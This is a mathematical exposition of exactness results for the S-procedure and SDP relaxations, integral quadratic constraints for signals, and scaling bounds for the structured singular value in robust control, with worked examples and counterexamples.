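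*Separable QCQPs and Their Exact SDP Relaxations* also points out that the condition doesn't depend on the constants in the constraints, so the relaxation is exact for every choice of them. This lets us mix structures when the variables fall into blocks and every function is a sum of one function per block. In a solution of the relaxation, each block contributes a certain amount to each constraint. If each block's relaxation is exact for every choice of constants, we can replace the solution block by block without exceeding these amounts. One block can therefore be convex while another satisfies the sign condition.

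### Mixed signs that the multipliers cannot cancel

Samuel Burer and Yinyu Ye found a test for problems with diagonal matrices and linear coefficients of mixed signs. We want to minimise a quadratic function f₀ subject to gᵢ ≤ 0. For given multipliers y, let mⱼ and ℓⱼ be the coefficients of xⱼ² and xⱼ in f₀ + Σ yᵢgᵢ. This sum is bounded below only if every mⱼ is nonnegative and ℓⱼ = 0 wherever mⱼ = 0. A problem passes the test if, for every j, no y ≥ 0 makes mⱼ and ℓⱼ both zero while keeping the other mₖ nonnegative. The best multipliers then make every mⱼ positive, so the weighted sum has a single minimiser and the bound is exact for the reason given earlier for two constraints. The test requires one linear program for each variable.

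The earlier problem with two intervals fails this test. It has f₀ = −2t² + 3t and the constraints t² − t ≤ 1 and t² − 3t ≤ 1. The multipliers 3/2 and 1/2 cancel both the quadratic and the linear term. If we replace the second constraint with t² − t/2 ≤ 1, cancelling the quadratic term requires y₁ + y₂ = 2. The linear coefficient is then 3 − y₁ − y₂/2, which is at least 1. The signs are still mixed, but the bound is now exact, at about −2.62.

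The survey *Exactness in SDP relaxations of QCQPs* (2021) derives the sign condition for diagonal matrices from a more general theory by Alex Wang and Fatma Kılınç-Karzan. They study the set of multipliers for which the matrix M of the weighted sum is positive semidefinite. If M is singular, the sum is bounded below only if its linear part vanishes on every vector z with Mz = 0. If no singular M meets this condition, M must be positive definite at the optimal multipliers, and the relaxation is exact. For diagonal matrices, this is Burer and Ye's test. The condition is harder to check for general matrices, because the set of multipliers can have very many faces, or curved ones, on which M is singular.

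A similar test works for forms plus constants whose graph is a forest. *Exact SDP relaxations of quadratically constrained quadratic programs with forest structures* (2020) tests, for each edge, whether valid multipliers can make the corresponding entry of M zero. A forest with n vertices has at most n − 1 edges, so the test solves at most n − 1 systems. Suppose the graph is connected and none of these entries can be zero. We can then make them all negative by changing the signs of variables, so M has at most one zero eigenvalue by the Perron-Frobenius theorem. An optimal X satisfies M•X = 0, so it has rank one and gives a real solution. *Exact SDP relaxations for quadratic programs with bipartite graph structures* extends the result to bipartite graphs under some feasibility conditions.

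### A condition from 2026

Chancelier and De Lara published a condition in September 2026 that puts different requirements on the objective and the constraints. There must be an invertible matrix S and a vector w̄ such that the change of variables z = S(w − w̄) has two effects:

- Each constraint function becomes a weighted sum of the squares wⱼ² plus a constant, with no linear terms.
- The objective becomes wᵀΛw + δᵀw plus a constant, and there are signs εᵢ = ±1 for which εᵢδᵢ ≤ 0 for every i and εᵢεⱼΛᵢⱼ ≤ 0 whenever i ≠ j.

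The minimisation problem is then equivalent to a convex problem in the squares wⱼ². The constraints can be equalities or two-sided bounds, and the objective can also include any convex function of the constraint values. For two ellipsoids with the same centre, a change of variables always makes both constraints diagonal, so one only has to check the signs in the objective.

Kim and Kojima's condition does not require the objective's matrix to become diagonal too, although Chancelier and De Lara write that, as far as they know, all earlier results do. The results by Shuzhong Zhang that Kim and Kojima generalised already combined diagonal constraints with a non-diagonal objective. In the right coordinates, Chancelier and De Lara's condition is a case of the sign condition on graphs. They add a converse, which is that the least value of wᵀΛw + δᵀw for fixed squares wⱼ² is a convex function of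 those squares only if suitable signs εᵢ exist.

The algorithm checks the signs quickly in given coordinates. Finding the coordinates can be harder, because several changes of variables may make the constraints diagonal, and the signs may work for only some of those changes. For example, if the only constraint is a ball around the origin, we can choose the eigenvectors of Λ as axes, and suitable signs always exist.

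One of their propositions directly concerns the S-procedure with diagonal forms as constraints. As printed, it does not restrict the signs in f, and it is false because the three-variable counterexample satisfies all its hypotheses. With the sign requirement and a Slater point, the claim follows from applying Farkas's theorem to the squares of the variables. Because the constraints are linear in these squares, a feasible point with no zero coordinate can replace the Slater point, which extends the result to equalities such as xᵢ² = 1.

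### Constraints that work for every objective

Some conditions restrict only the constraints and apply to every quadratic f. Arima, Kim and Kojima give two such conditions, which allow infinitely many constraints, in *Exact SDP relaxations for a class of quadratic programs* (2024). The central idea in this area is the rank-one generated cone. When the constraints are quadratic forms with matrices Bᵢ, let J be the set of positive semidefinite matrices X with Bᵢ•X ≤ 0 for every i. J is rank-one generated if every X in J is a sum of matrices ppᵀ that are also in J.

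If J has this property and A•X is negative, then pᵀAp is negative for at least one of the vectors p, and that p is a counterexample to the implication. The S-procedure is therefore lossless for every form f if there is a Slater point. If J lacks the property, some X in J is not such a sum. A hyperplane then separates X from all the sums, and its coefficients form a matrix A for which the S-procedure is lossy.

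The property holds, for example, if the boundaries of the constraints never cross, so that xᵀBᵢx = 0 implies xᵀBⱼx ≤ 0 whenever i ≠ j. J is generated by the matrices X in J that are not sums of other matrices in J, apart from multiples of themselves, so it is enough to show that each such X has rank one. If Bᵢ•X = 0 for some i, the rotation recipe from the first section writes X as a sum of terms ppᵀ with pᵀBᵢp = 0. These vectors p satisfy all the other constraints, so every term is in J, and X must be a multiple of a single term. If X satisfies every constraint strictly and had rank two or more, we could add or subtract a small multiple of one of its rank-one terms without leaving J. X would then be a sum of other matrices in J, so its rank must be one.

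For instance, x may lie in a large ball but outside several smaller balls within it. If the smaller balls do not overlap, the S-procedure is lossless for every quadratic function on this region, however many smaller balls there are. The constraints x² ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0 do not meet the condition, because x = −1 satisfies the first with equality but violates the second. To check the condition, we test each pair of constraints separately. If xᵀBᵢx takes both positive and negative values, the non-strict version of Finsler's lemma reduces each test to a search for one multiplier.

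### Small balls

Polyak published a theorem in 2001 that needs no special matrices but only applies close to a point. Let F(x) = (f(x), g₁(x), ..., gₘ(x)), and let G(x) be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of these functions. At a point a, let ν be the smallest number |G(a)ᵀu| over all unit vectors u. It is positive exactly when the gradients at a are linearly independent, so there can be at most n functions. Let L be a number with

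‖G(x) − G(z)‖ ≤ L|x − z| for all x and z.

If ν is positive, F maps every ball around a with radius less than ν/(2L) onto a convex set.

In the proof, let x and z be points in a ball of radius ε around a, at distance d from each other. The value of F at their midpoint differs from the average of F(x) and F(z) by at most Ld²/8. Within the ball, the gradients change by at most Lε, so we can reach a point where F equals this average by moving at most Ld²/(8(ν − Lε)) from the midpoint. Because the ball is round, the midpoint is at least d²/(8ε) from its surface. The new point is therefore inside the ball if Lε ≤ ν − Lε, that is, if ε ≤ ν/(2L).

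For F(x) = (x₁, x₂ + x₁²) at the origin, ν = 1 and L = 2, so the theorem guarantees a convex image for radii below 1/4. A direct calculation shows that the image is convex up to radius 1/2. The guaranteed radius is easy to compute because ν is a singular value of G(a) and the largest eigenvalues of the matrices give a suitable L.

If the image of the ball is convex and the ball contains a Slater point, the hyperplane argument gives multipliers for which f + Σ yᵢgᵢ is nonnegative on the ball. The S-lemma then gives one more multiplier, for the ball constraint |x − a|² ≤ ε², that makes the sum nonnegative everywhere. The S-procedure is therefore lossless if we include the ball as a constraint.

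For pure forms, the theorem gives no information at the origin, because all the gradients are zero there and ν = 0. At any other point a, the gradients satisfy ‖G(a)‖ ≤ L|a|, so ν is at most L|a| and the radius is less than |a|/2. A ball of that size around a contains only points whose direction from the origin is within 30 degrees of a. An implication between forms concerns all directions, so the theorem is not enough to decide whether it holds.

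### Recognising convexity in general

All these conditions are sufficient for convexity or exactness, and most are easy to check. There is probably no efficient test that recognises every convex joint image, because Motakuri Ramana and Alan Goldman showed in *Quadratic maps with convex images*, a report from the 1990s, that deciding whether a given list of quadratic functions has a convex joint image is NP-hard. Recognising a lossless S-procedure may be easier or harder, since multipliers can exist even if the joint image is not convex.

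## Why can any number of constraints be combined for signals over infinite time?

A signal is a vector x(t) that changes with time, and over infinite time one signal can follow another. If the gap between them is long, the integral of a quadratic expression over the combined signal is almost the sum of the two separate integrals. This makes the joint image convex once we include its boundary points, so the S-procedure is lossless for any finite number of constraints.

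### Integral quadratic constraints

The energy of a signal is the integral of |x(t)|² from time zero to infinity, and every signal in this section has finite energy. The simplest quadratic form on such signals is

g(x) = ∫ x(t)ᵀBx(t) dt,

and an integral quadratic constraint is the requirement that g(x) ≤ 0. Jönsson (2001), in *Lecture Notes on Integral Quadratic Constraints*, lists examples for a component with input v and output w. If the output never has more energy than the input, then ∫ (w² − v²) dt ≤ 0. If w always lies between αv and βv, as in the control loop of the first section, then ∫ (w − αv)(w − βv) dt ≤ 0. The original condition holds at every instant, while the integral constraint only requires it to hold in total.

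A form can also relate values of the signal at different times by passing it through a filter first. One example in Jönsson's notes is saturation, which leaves v unchanged between −1 and 1 and cuts it off outside that range. It satisfies

∫ (v − w)(w + h∗w) dt ≥ 0

for every function h with ∫ |h(t)| dt ≤ 1, where h∗w is a weighted sum of the values of w at other times. Each choice of h gives another constraint on the same component, so an engineer can easily have more constraints than the theorems for vectors allow.

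All these forms are time-invariant, meaning that delaying the signal does not change their value. Each is the integral of x̂(ω)*Π(ω)x̂(ω) over all frequencies ω, where x̂ is the Fourier transform of the signal and Π(ω) is a Hermitian matrix.

### The theorem of Megretski and Treil

Let f, g₁, ..., gₘ be continuous time-invariant quadratic forms on signals of finite energy, and suppose that some signal x̄ satisfies gᵢ(x̄) < 0 for every i. Then f(x) ≥ 0 for every signal with all gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 if and only if there are multipliers yᵢ ≥ 0 with

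f(x) + y₁g₁(x) + ... + yₘgₘ(x) ≥ 0 for every signal x.

Alexandre Megretski and Sergei Treil proved this for any finite number m of constraints in 1990, according to Fradkov. The course slides *Nonlinear Control Theory 2017* state the theorem for any subspace of signals that is closed under delay, so it can cover signals that satisfy the equations of a linear system.

The signal x̄ is a Slater point, and the theorem can fail without one. The earlier example of x₁x₂ with the constraint x₁² ≤ 0 still has no multiplier when both forms are integrated over time.

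Jönsson shows that, for given multipliers yᵢ, the weighted sum is nonnegative for every signal exactly when its matrix Π₀(ω) + Σ yᵢΠᵢ(ω) is positive semidefinite at every frequency ω. If the filters have finitely many internal states, the Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov lemma turns these infinitely many conditions into a single matrix inequality, so a semidefinite solver can search for the multipliers.

### The delay argument

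Take two signals x and z, and let z_T be z delayed by a time T. For a form g with a constant matrix B,

g(x + z_T) = g(x) + g(z) + 2 ∫ x(t)ᵀBz(t − T) dt.

The delayed signal is zero before time T, and the energy of x after time T tends to zero as T grows, so the cross term also tends to zero. The same is true if the form contains a stable filter, because the filter's response to x fades. There are only finitely many forms, so one long enough delay makes all their cross terms small.

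The value vector of x + z_T thus approaches the sum of the value vectors of x and z. If we first multiply x by √λ and z by √(1 − λ), the limit is the weighted average of the two value vectors, with weights λ and 1 − λ. The closure of the joint image, which is the image together with its boundary points, is therefore a convex cone.

Now suppose the implication holds. Then the joint image contains no point whose coordinates are all negative. The set of such points is open, so the closure of the joint image contains none of them either, and the hyperplane argument from the first section gives the multipliers.

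Two short scalar signals, x and z, show how fast the cross terms vanish. The signal x is 1 for one second and then zero, while z is 1 for one second, −1 for the next and then zero. The first form is the energy, which is 1 for x and 2 for z. For the second form, we pass a signal s through the filter y′ = s − y, with y(0) = 0, and integrate the product sy, which gives about 0.368 for x and 0.336 for z.

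If the delay T is less than one second, the signals overlap, and the energy of x + z_T is 3 + 2(1 − T). For longer delays it is exactly 3. The second form takes longer to settle, because the filter still holds a fading remnant of x when z_T arrives. For T ≥ 1 its value is

0.704 + (e − 1)³e^(−T−2), or about 0.704 + 0.687e^(−T).

This is 0.957 at T = 1 and 0.709 at T = 5, and at T = 10 it differs from the sum of the separate values by about 0.00003. The cross term is never exactly zero, so the proof uses the closure of the joint image.

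For scalar signals, a shorter argument also works. Each quadratic form is a weighted integral of |x̂(ω)|², so it is linear in |x̂(ω)|², just as a diagonal form is linear in the squares of its variables. Signals with several components need the delay argument.

### Vectors of fixed length

In the first section's counterexample with three constraints, the matrix X that satisfied the relaxation was a sum of ppᵀ over the vectors (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), each of which violated one constraint. A signal can take these three values in turn, for one second each. The integral of f is then −0.6 and the integral of each constraint is −0.2, so the signal satisfies all three constraints and the implication is false for signals. There are still no multipliers, but losslessness requires them only when the implication is true.

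More generally, a form with a constant matrix B equals B•X, where X is the integral of x(t)x(t)ᵀ. A signal can make X any positive semidefinite matrix, so every solution of the semidefinite relaxation comes from some signal. For forms that also involve filters, we need the long gaps as well.

The proof fails for ordinary vectors, and an abstract version that Yakubovich developed and Fradkov describes shows why. It replaces the delays with a sequence of linear maps T₁, T₂, and so on, with two properties. As k grows, the value of each form at Tₖx must approach its value at x, and the inner product of Tₖx with every fixed signal must tend to zero. Long delays have both properties. For vectors with n coordinates, the second property makes every coordinate of Tₖx tend to zero, so the value of every form at Tₖx also tends to zero. By the first property, the value of every form at x must then be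 zero, so such maps exist only if the forms are zero everywhere.

The same limitation returns if each constraint must hold at every frequency separately, not just in total. The signal's value at each frequency is a complex vector of fixed length, so the limits for complex vectors apply. According to *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015), combining two such constraints is tight, but combining three or more is not always tight.

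### What this means for stability

Consider a loop in which a known linear system G and an uncertain component Δ feed each other, with v = Gw + e and w = Δ(v), where e is a disturbance. The loop is stable if the energy of v and w is at most some fixed multiple γ of the energy of e. This is the statement that

f = γ ∫ |e|² dt − ∫ (|v|² + |w|²) dt

is nonnegative whenever v and w satisfy the integral constraints known for Δ. All the terms are time-invariant quadratic forms, so the theorem supplies multipliers if the statement is true for all such signals. Setting e = 0 then gives Σ yᵢgᵢ(Gw, w) ≥ ∫ (|Gw|² + |w|²) dt for every w.

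Conversely, multipliers of this kind prove stability if, for every τ between 0 and 1, the loop equations have a solution and the constraints still hold when we weaken the component to τΔ. The loop is stable at τ = 0, and Jönsson shows that it stays stable as τ rises to 1 in small steps of fixed size.

Jönsson also argues that multipliers are necessary if the loop must be stable for every component that satisfies the constraints. The argument assumes that any pair of signals satisfying the constraints is the input and output of some such component. This needs a separate proof, because the component must satisfy the constraints for all other inputs too, and its output must not depend on future inputs.

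For components that are limited only in gain, there are complete results. Suppose a system M produces the inputs v = Mw of several components, and each component's output wᵢ has at most the energy of its input vᵢ. If we write the multipliers as dᵢ², the condition is that

Σ dᵢ² ∫ |vᵢ|² dt < Σ dᵢ² ∫ |wᵢ|² dt

for every nonzero w, with a fixed margin. In other words, M has a gain below one after we rescale the ith input and output by the constant dᵢ. Engineers call this the constant scaling test.

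Shamma (1994), in *Robust stability with time-varying structured uncertainty*, proved that the test is both necessary and sufficient for any number of components if they may vary arbitrarily in time. Paganini (1995), in *Robust Stability Under Mixed Time Varying, Time Invariant and Parametric Uncertainty*, reports that Megretski proved this independently. If M and the components are constant complex matrices instead of systems acting on signals, the corresponding test is exact for every M only when there are few components.

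Seiler, Topcu and colleagues note in *Parameter-dependent Lyapunov functions for linear systems with constant uncertainties* that passing the test also gives a single quadratic Lyapunov function that proves stability for all the allowed time variations. This function is a measure of the system's internal state that keeps decreasing.

### Fast and slow variation

A small loop in discrete time shows what time variation can do. Let

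v₁(k) = 0.6(w₂(k) + w₂(k − 1)), v₂(k) = 0.6(w₁(k − 1) − w₁(k − 2)),

and let the two components multiply their inputs by δ₁(k) and δ₂(k), which lie between −1 and 1. The first filter has its largest gain, 1.2, for constant signals. The second also has a largest gain of 1.2, but for signals that alternate in sign. Rescaling by constants multiplies one gain by some number and divides the other by the same number, so at least one of them stays at 1.2 or more. The constant scaling test therefore fails.

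If δ₁ and δ₂ are fixed, the loop is nevertheless stable, because

w₂(k) = 0.36δ₁δ₂(w₂(k − 1) − w₂(k − 3)),

and the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most 0.72. But if δ₁(k) = (−1)ᵏ and δ₂(k) = −(−1)ᵏ, the equation becomes

w₂(k) = 0.36(w₂(k − 1) + 2w₂(k − 2) + w₂(k − 3)).

The coefficients are now positive and add up to 1.44, so a positive signal grows without bound. The first component turns a constant signal into an alternating one, the second filter amplifies it, and the second component turns it back into a constant signal. Both components satisfy their energy bounds, because these limit only the total energy, not the energy at each frequency.

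A fixed linear component with gain at most one cannot move energy between frequencies, so its output is no larger than its input at every frequency. This justifies a weaker test in which the scalings may depend on frequency. In the example, the two gains at frequency ω are 1.2|cos(ω/2)| and 1.2|sin(ω/2)|. Their product is 0.72|sin ω|, so a suitable scaling at each frequency brings both to at most √0.72, about 0.85, and the loop passes this test.

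Poolla and Tikku proved that this second test is exact for slow variation, as Paganini reports. A loop passes exactly when, for some positive rate, it is stable for all components that vary more slowly than that rate. To measure a component's rate, we take the difference between applying it before a one-step delay and applying it after, then divide the gain of that difference by the gain of the component. This rate is 0 for fixed components and 2, the maximum, for multiplication by (−1)ᵏ.

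Poolla and Tikku also show that a rate of 2 sin(θ/2) is enough to move power between frequencies θ apart. The example requires moving power from frequency 0 to π, which corresponds to the maximum rate. A slow component can move power only to nearby frequencies, where a continuous scaling has almost the same value.

Sometimes the same uncertain operator δ acts on several channels, so that w = δv in each of them. Every weighted sum of the outputs then has at most the energy of the same weighted sum of the inputs. This gives infinitely many scalar constraints, which are equivalent to the single matrix constraint that ∫ (vvᵀ − wwᵀ) dt is positive semidefinite. Fradkov extends the delay argument to such constraints, with positive semidefinite matrices as multipliers. Ball, Groenewald and ter Horst (2014) prove in *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* that scaling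 is exact for any combination of repeated and separate blocks if the blocks can be arbitrary linear operators on signals.

### The worst component in the class

All these results are exact for a whole class of components. If no multipliers exist, some component that satisfies the constraints makes the loop unstable, or comes arbitrarily close to doing so, but it may not be the component in the actual system. If the gains in the example above are constant, the loop is stable. The scaling test still fails because the energy bounds leave out the fact that the gains are constant.

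Khong and Kao (2019), in *Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints*, prove results of this kind for linear components that do not vary in time, and describe a case from robotics in which the whole class matters. A robot may touch an environment that its designers know only to be passive, meaning that it cannot give out more energy than it has received. To be stable with every such environment, the robot must itself satisfy a strict form of passivity, although a robot that fails this condition may still be stable against a particular wall.

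*Stability Analysis of Discrete-time Lur'e Systems with Slope-restricted Odd Monotonic Nonlinearities* (Kim and Braatz, 2015) gives numerical examples that show how much the choice of class matters. Kim and Braatz study components whose output lies between 0 and ξ times the input, and compute the largest ξ for which they can prove stability. Using only these bounds, which let the slope change arbitrarily from one moment to the next, they reach ξ = 1.03 in their first example. Adding a limit on the component's local slope raises this to 2.45, and also requiring the component to be an odd function raises it to 2.56. In another example, the slope limit raises ξ from 0.037 to 19.2. The loop is the same each time, but each added constraint excludes components that could have made it unstable.

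Even infinitely many constraints may not distinguish one component from all others. The constraints given earlier for saturation hold for every odd function whose slope stays between 0 and 1, so a proof based on them must hold for all of those functions. The same applies to recurrent neural networks if we describe their activation functions only by integral constraints.

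## How many blocks of structured uncertainty can be handled exactly?

The S-procedure is exact for every control loop whose unknown part consists of up to three separate complex matrices. An unknown number that acts on several signals counts as two matrices, as does a real parameter.

At a single frequency, a linear system that does not change with time acts as a fixed complex matrix M. If the unknown components don't change with time either, they also act as matrices, which we place along the diagonal of a larger matrix Δ. The loop equations are v = Mw and w = Δv, and they have a nonzero solution exactly when I − MΔ is singular. The structured singular value measures how large Δ must be for this to happen:

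μ(M) = 1 / min{‖Δ‖ : Δ has the given blocks and det(I − MΔ) = 0},

where ‖Δ‖ is the largest singular value, the most by which Δ can stretch a vector. If no such Δ exists, μ(M) = 0. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, show that a stable system M stays stable in the loop with every stable, time-invariant Δ of gain at most β exactly when μ is below 1/β at all frequencies.

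Structured uncertainty can contain two types of block. A full block can be any complex matrix of its size, while a repeated scalar block δI multiplies several signals by the same unknown number δ. With one full block, the structured singular value μ(M) is ‖M‖. With one repeated scalar block, it is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue of M. Other structures give values between these two, which are harder to compute.

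### The scaling bound

Suppose all the blocks are full, and let wⱼ and vⱼ be the parts of w and v that belong to block j. Some Δⱼ with ‖Δⱼ‖ ≤ 1 takes vⱼ to wⱼ exactly when |wⱼ| ≤ |vⱼ|. Therefore μ(M) < 1 means that no nonzero w satisfies all the constraints

gⱼ(w) = |wⱼ|² − |(Mw)ⱼ|² ≤ 0.

Each gⱼ is a Hermitian form, so there is one Hermitian constraint per block. The function to prove nonnegative is f = −|w|², which is nonnegative only at w = 0. As in the constant scaling test for signals, the S-procedure looks for multipliers dⱼ > 0 that make Σ dⱼgⱼ(w) positive for every nonzero w. If D is the diagonal matrix that repeats each dⱼ along its block, this says that D − M*DM is positive definite, or equivalently that

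‖D^(1/2) M D^(−1/2)‖ < 1.

Rescaling M rescales both μ and this norm, so the smallest value of the norm over all D is an upper bound for μ(M). To compute this bound, we fix a number β and check whether some D makes M*DM − β²D negative definite, which is a convex problem in D. We then narrow down β by bisection.

For example, let M have the rows (0, 4) and (1, 0), with two 1 × 1 blocks δ₁ and δ₂. Then det(I − MΔ) = 1 − 4δ₁δ₂, so the smallest Δ that makes I − MΔ singular has |δ₁| = |δ₂| = 1/2, and μ(M) = 2. Without scaling, the upper bound is ‖M‖ = 4. With d₂ = 4d₁, both nonzero entries of the scaled matrix are 2, so the bound is 2, which equals μ(M).

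### Three full blocks

With three full blocks, exactness follows from the convexity of the joint image of three Hermitian forms. Suppose μ(M) < 1. At every unit vector w, at least one of g₁, g₂ and g₃ is then positive. The unit sphere is closed and bounded, so for some ε > 0 at least one of them is always greater than ε. The three forms gⱼ − ε|w|² are therefore never all negative, and a hyperplane gives numbers dⱼ ≥ 0, not all zero, with

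Σ dⱼgⱼ(w) ≥ ε(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)|w|² for every w.

If one of the dⱼ is zero, we can raise it slightly and keep the sum positive. We use the margin ε in place of a Slater point, which cannot exist here because the constraints have no nonzero solution.

Redheffer proved the result for two full blocks in 1959, and Doyle proved it for three in 1982. Doyle's proof first finds the best scaling and then uses the convexity of the joint range of two Hermitian forms on a unit sphere, so it needs only the Hausdorff-Toeplitz theorem.

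### The four-block counterexample

Morton and Doyle found a 4 × 4 matrix in 1985 for which the bound is not exact with four 1 × 1 blocks. It has the form M = UV*, where U and V are 4 × 2 matrices with orthonormal columns. For a unit vector η with two complex coordinates, w = Vη gives v = Uη, so M preserves the length of these vectors. It shortens all others. Morton and Doyle chose the entries so that the differences |vⱼ|² − |wⱼ|² for the first three blocks are

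0.423p, 0.423q and 0.423r,

where p, q and r are the forms in η that showed earlier why three complex constraints can be lossy. Since |v| = |w|, the fourth difference is −0.423(p + q + r).

A Δ of norm at most 1 could make the loop singular only if all four differences |vⱼ|² − |wⱼ|² were zero. They are never all zero, because p² + q² + r² = 1 for every unit η, so μ(M) < 1. Scaling still cannot lower the bound below 1. For any D, the sum Σ dⱼ(|vⱼ|² − |wⱼ|²) is linear in (p, q, r), which ranges over the whole unit sphere. The sum therefore has opposite values at opposite points and cannot be negative everywhere.

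Packard and Doyle estimated μ(M) at about 0.87326 by numerical search, so the bound of 1 is about 15 per cent too high. We can add further blocks and fill the new rows and columns of M with zeros, so the bound can also be inexact for any larger number of blocks.

Even with many blocks, the bound equals μ if the best D exists and the largest singular value of the scaled matrix occurs only once. Suppose that value is 1, with right singular vector w and left singular vector v. A small change in dⱼ changes the norm in proportion to |vⱼ|² − |wⱼ|². At the best scaling these differences must all be zero, so some Δ of norm 1 takes v to w. This argument does not apply to the four-block example, where the largest singular value occurs twice.

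The upper bound for μ was good in practice before anyone knew why. Packard and Doyle recall that engineers at Honeywell routinely computed upper and lower bounds that were usually within a few per cent of each other. *The gap between complex structured singular value and its upper bound is infinite* later showed that this closeness is not guaranteed in general.

### Repeated scalars

Let S be the number of repeated scalar blocks and F the number of full blocks. A scalar that appears only once counts as a full 1 × 1 block. Packard and Doyle show that the scaling bound is exact for every M if

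2S + F ≤ 3,

and that for every other combination of S and F there are matrices for which it is not. Besides one, two or three full blocks, the rule allows one repeated scalar, alone or with one full block.

A repeated scalar gives a matrix constraint, as the repeated operators did in the previous section. There is a δ with |δ| ≤ 1 and w₁ = δv₁ exactly when v₁v₁* − w₁w₁* is positive semidefinite. The multiplier for this constraint is a positive definite matrix D₁.

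To prove exactness for one repeated scalar and one full block, suppose that the best scaling has already brought ‖M‖ to 1. The relaxation then gives several independent vectors w whose lengths M preserves, and for which, with v = Mw, the sums of v₁v₁* and w₁w₁* are equal. Let V₁ and W₁ be the matrices whose columns are the parts v₁ and w₁. Since V₁V₁* = W₁W₁*, there is a unitary matrix K with W₁ = V₁K. If x is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue δ, then |δ| = 1 and W₁x = δV₁x. Combining the vectors w with the coefficients in x therefore gives a single vector for which w₁ = δv₁. M preserves its length too, so |w₂| = |v₂|, which is enough for a full block of norm 1 to map v₂ to w₂.

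A second full block would need a condition of its own. Packard and Doyle show how much this can cost with an unknown δ that appears twice and two further complex numbers. Once we fix δ, the remaining 2 × 2 matrix has zeros on its diagonal, and its other two entries are

τ = (1 + aδ)/(1 − aδ) and 1/τ,

where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Their product is always 1, so μ = 1 whatever δ is. A scaling can balance the two entries for one value of τ, but the same scaling must work for every δ. For a = 1/2 the bound is at least 1.78, and as a approaches 1 it reaches at least 1 + √2, about 2.41. With two repeated scalars and no full blocks, the bound can also come arbitrarily close to 1 + √2 while μ is below 1.

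### Real parameters

Many unknowns, such as a mass or a spring's stiffness, are real numbers. Treating them as complex can make the bound far too large. For example, let M have the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and let one real δ appear twice. Then det(I − δM) = 1 + δ², which is never zero for real δ, so μ(M) = 0. But δ = i makes the determinant zero, and the bound from D alone is 1.

When δ is real, w = δv implies vw* = wv*. This is an equality, so its multiplier can be any Hermitian matrix G. The combined test, called (D,G)-scaling, asks whether

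M*DM + i(GM − M*G) − β²D

is negative definite for some D and G, where G is zero on the complex blocks. If so, μ(M) < β. In the example, D = I and G = −iM/2 reduce this expression to −β²I. This works for every β > 0, so the bound falls from 1 to the exact value, 0.

Meinsma, Shrivastava and Fu (1997), in *A Dual Formulation of Mixed μ and on the Losslessness of (D,G)-Scaling*, proved that the test is exact for every M if and only if

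2(mᵣ + m_c) + m_C ≤ 3,

where mᵣ counts real scalars, m_c repeated complex scalars and m_C full complex blocks. The only new structures this allows are one real scalar, repeated or not, alone or with one full complex block.

A real scalar counts as two even if it appears only once, because it then imposes two Hermitian constraints, the inequality |w|² ≤ |v|² and the equality Im(v̄w) = 0. If no scalar is repeated, the rule therefore allows at most three such constraints, as in the complex case.

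For one real number δ₁ and two complex numbers δ₂ and δ₃, Meinsma and colleagues give the matrix M with rows (0, 1, i), (i, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The loop is singular exactly when

δ₂δ₃ + iδ₁(δ₂ + δ₃) = 1.

If δ₁ is real, at least one of the three numbers must have absolute value 1 or more, so μ(M) = 1. The bound is √3, about 1.73. If δ₁ can be complex, then δ₁ = −i/√3 and δ₂ = δ₃ = 1/√3 satisfy the equation, so √3 is the exact value for three complex numbers. The gap arises because G does not exclude this complex δ₁.

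Packard and Doyle show that if M is real and there are two full blocks, the smallest Δ that makes the loop singular can be chosen to be real. The complex bound is then exact for real blocks as well. This fails for three 1 × 1 blocks, and they give a real M for which only complex values of Δ reach the minimum.

Meinsma and colleagues also give a short proof of Peter Young's theorem that the bound is exact for every structure if M has rank one. For large problems in general, Young and Doyle point out in *Properties of the Mixed μ Problem and Its Bounds* that current methods can guarantee easy computation only when μ equals its upper bound, and that results in complexity theory rule out this equality.

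### Lossless sets

A matrix multiplier such as D₁ or G stands for infinitely many scalar constraints at once. Iwasaki, Meinsma and Fu published a theorem for such families in 2000, which Massera, Terra and Wolf (2018), in *Optimal Guaranteed Cost Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems subject to Structured Uncertainties*, restate. The theorem replaces the list of constraints with a set 𝒮 of Hermitian matrices. This set is lossless if it has three properties:

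- 𝒮 is convex.
- If S is in 𝒮, so is every positive multiple of S.
- If a nonzero positive semidefinite X satisfies S•X ≤ 0 for every S in 𝒮, then X is a sum of rank(X) matrices pp* for which p*Sp ≤ 0 for every S in 𝒮.

The generalised S-procedure says that, for a lossless set 𝒮 and any Hermitian matrix A, the following are equivalent:

- x*Ax > 0 for every nonzero x that satisfies x*Sx ≤ 0 for all S in 𝒮.
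- A + S is positive definite for some S in 𝒮.

(Massera and colleagues print the first inequality as non-strict, but the theorem is then false. A = 0 is a counterexample if 𝒮 consists of the positive multiples of one indefinite matrix.)

The proof combines the two tests from the first section. If no A + S is positive definite, a separating hyperplane gives a nonzero positive semidefinite X with (A + S)•X ≤ 0 for every S in 𝒮. Scaling S up shows that S•X ≤ 0, and scaling it down toward zero shows that A•X ≤ 0. The rest follows the argument for rank-one generated cones, which have nearly the same property. X splits into terms pp* that each satisfy every constraint, and one of these terms contradicts the first statement. For a single constraint, the rotation recipe proves the third property.

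### Frequency ranges

An important lossless set describes a range of frequencies. In a linear system with state x and input u, the state's rate of change y = ẋ is a fixed linear function of x and u, and at frequency ω it equals iωx. Suppose we want to prove that a Hermitian form h(x, u) is positive for every nonzero pair (x, u) that satisfies y = iωx for some ω between −ϖ and ϖ.

Such an ω exists exactly when

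xy* + yx* = 0 and ϖ²xx* − yy* is positive semidefinite.

The second condition forces y to be a multiple of x, by a factor of absolute value at most ϖ, and the first makes that factor imaginary. The equality has a Hermitian multiplier P and the inequality a positive semidefinite multiplier Q. Together they give the set of forms

y*Qy − ϖ²x*Qx + x*Py + y*Px.

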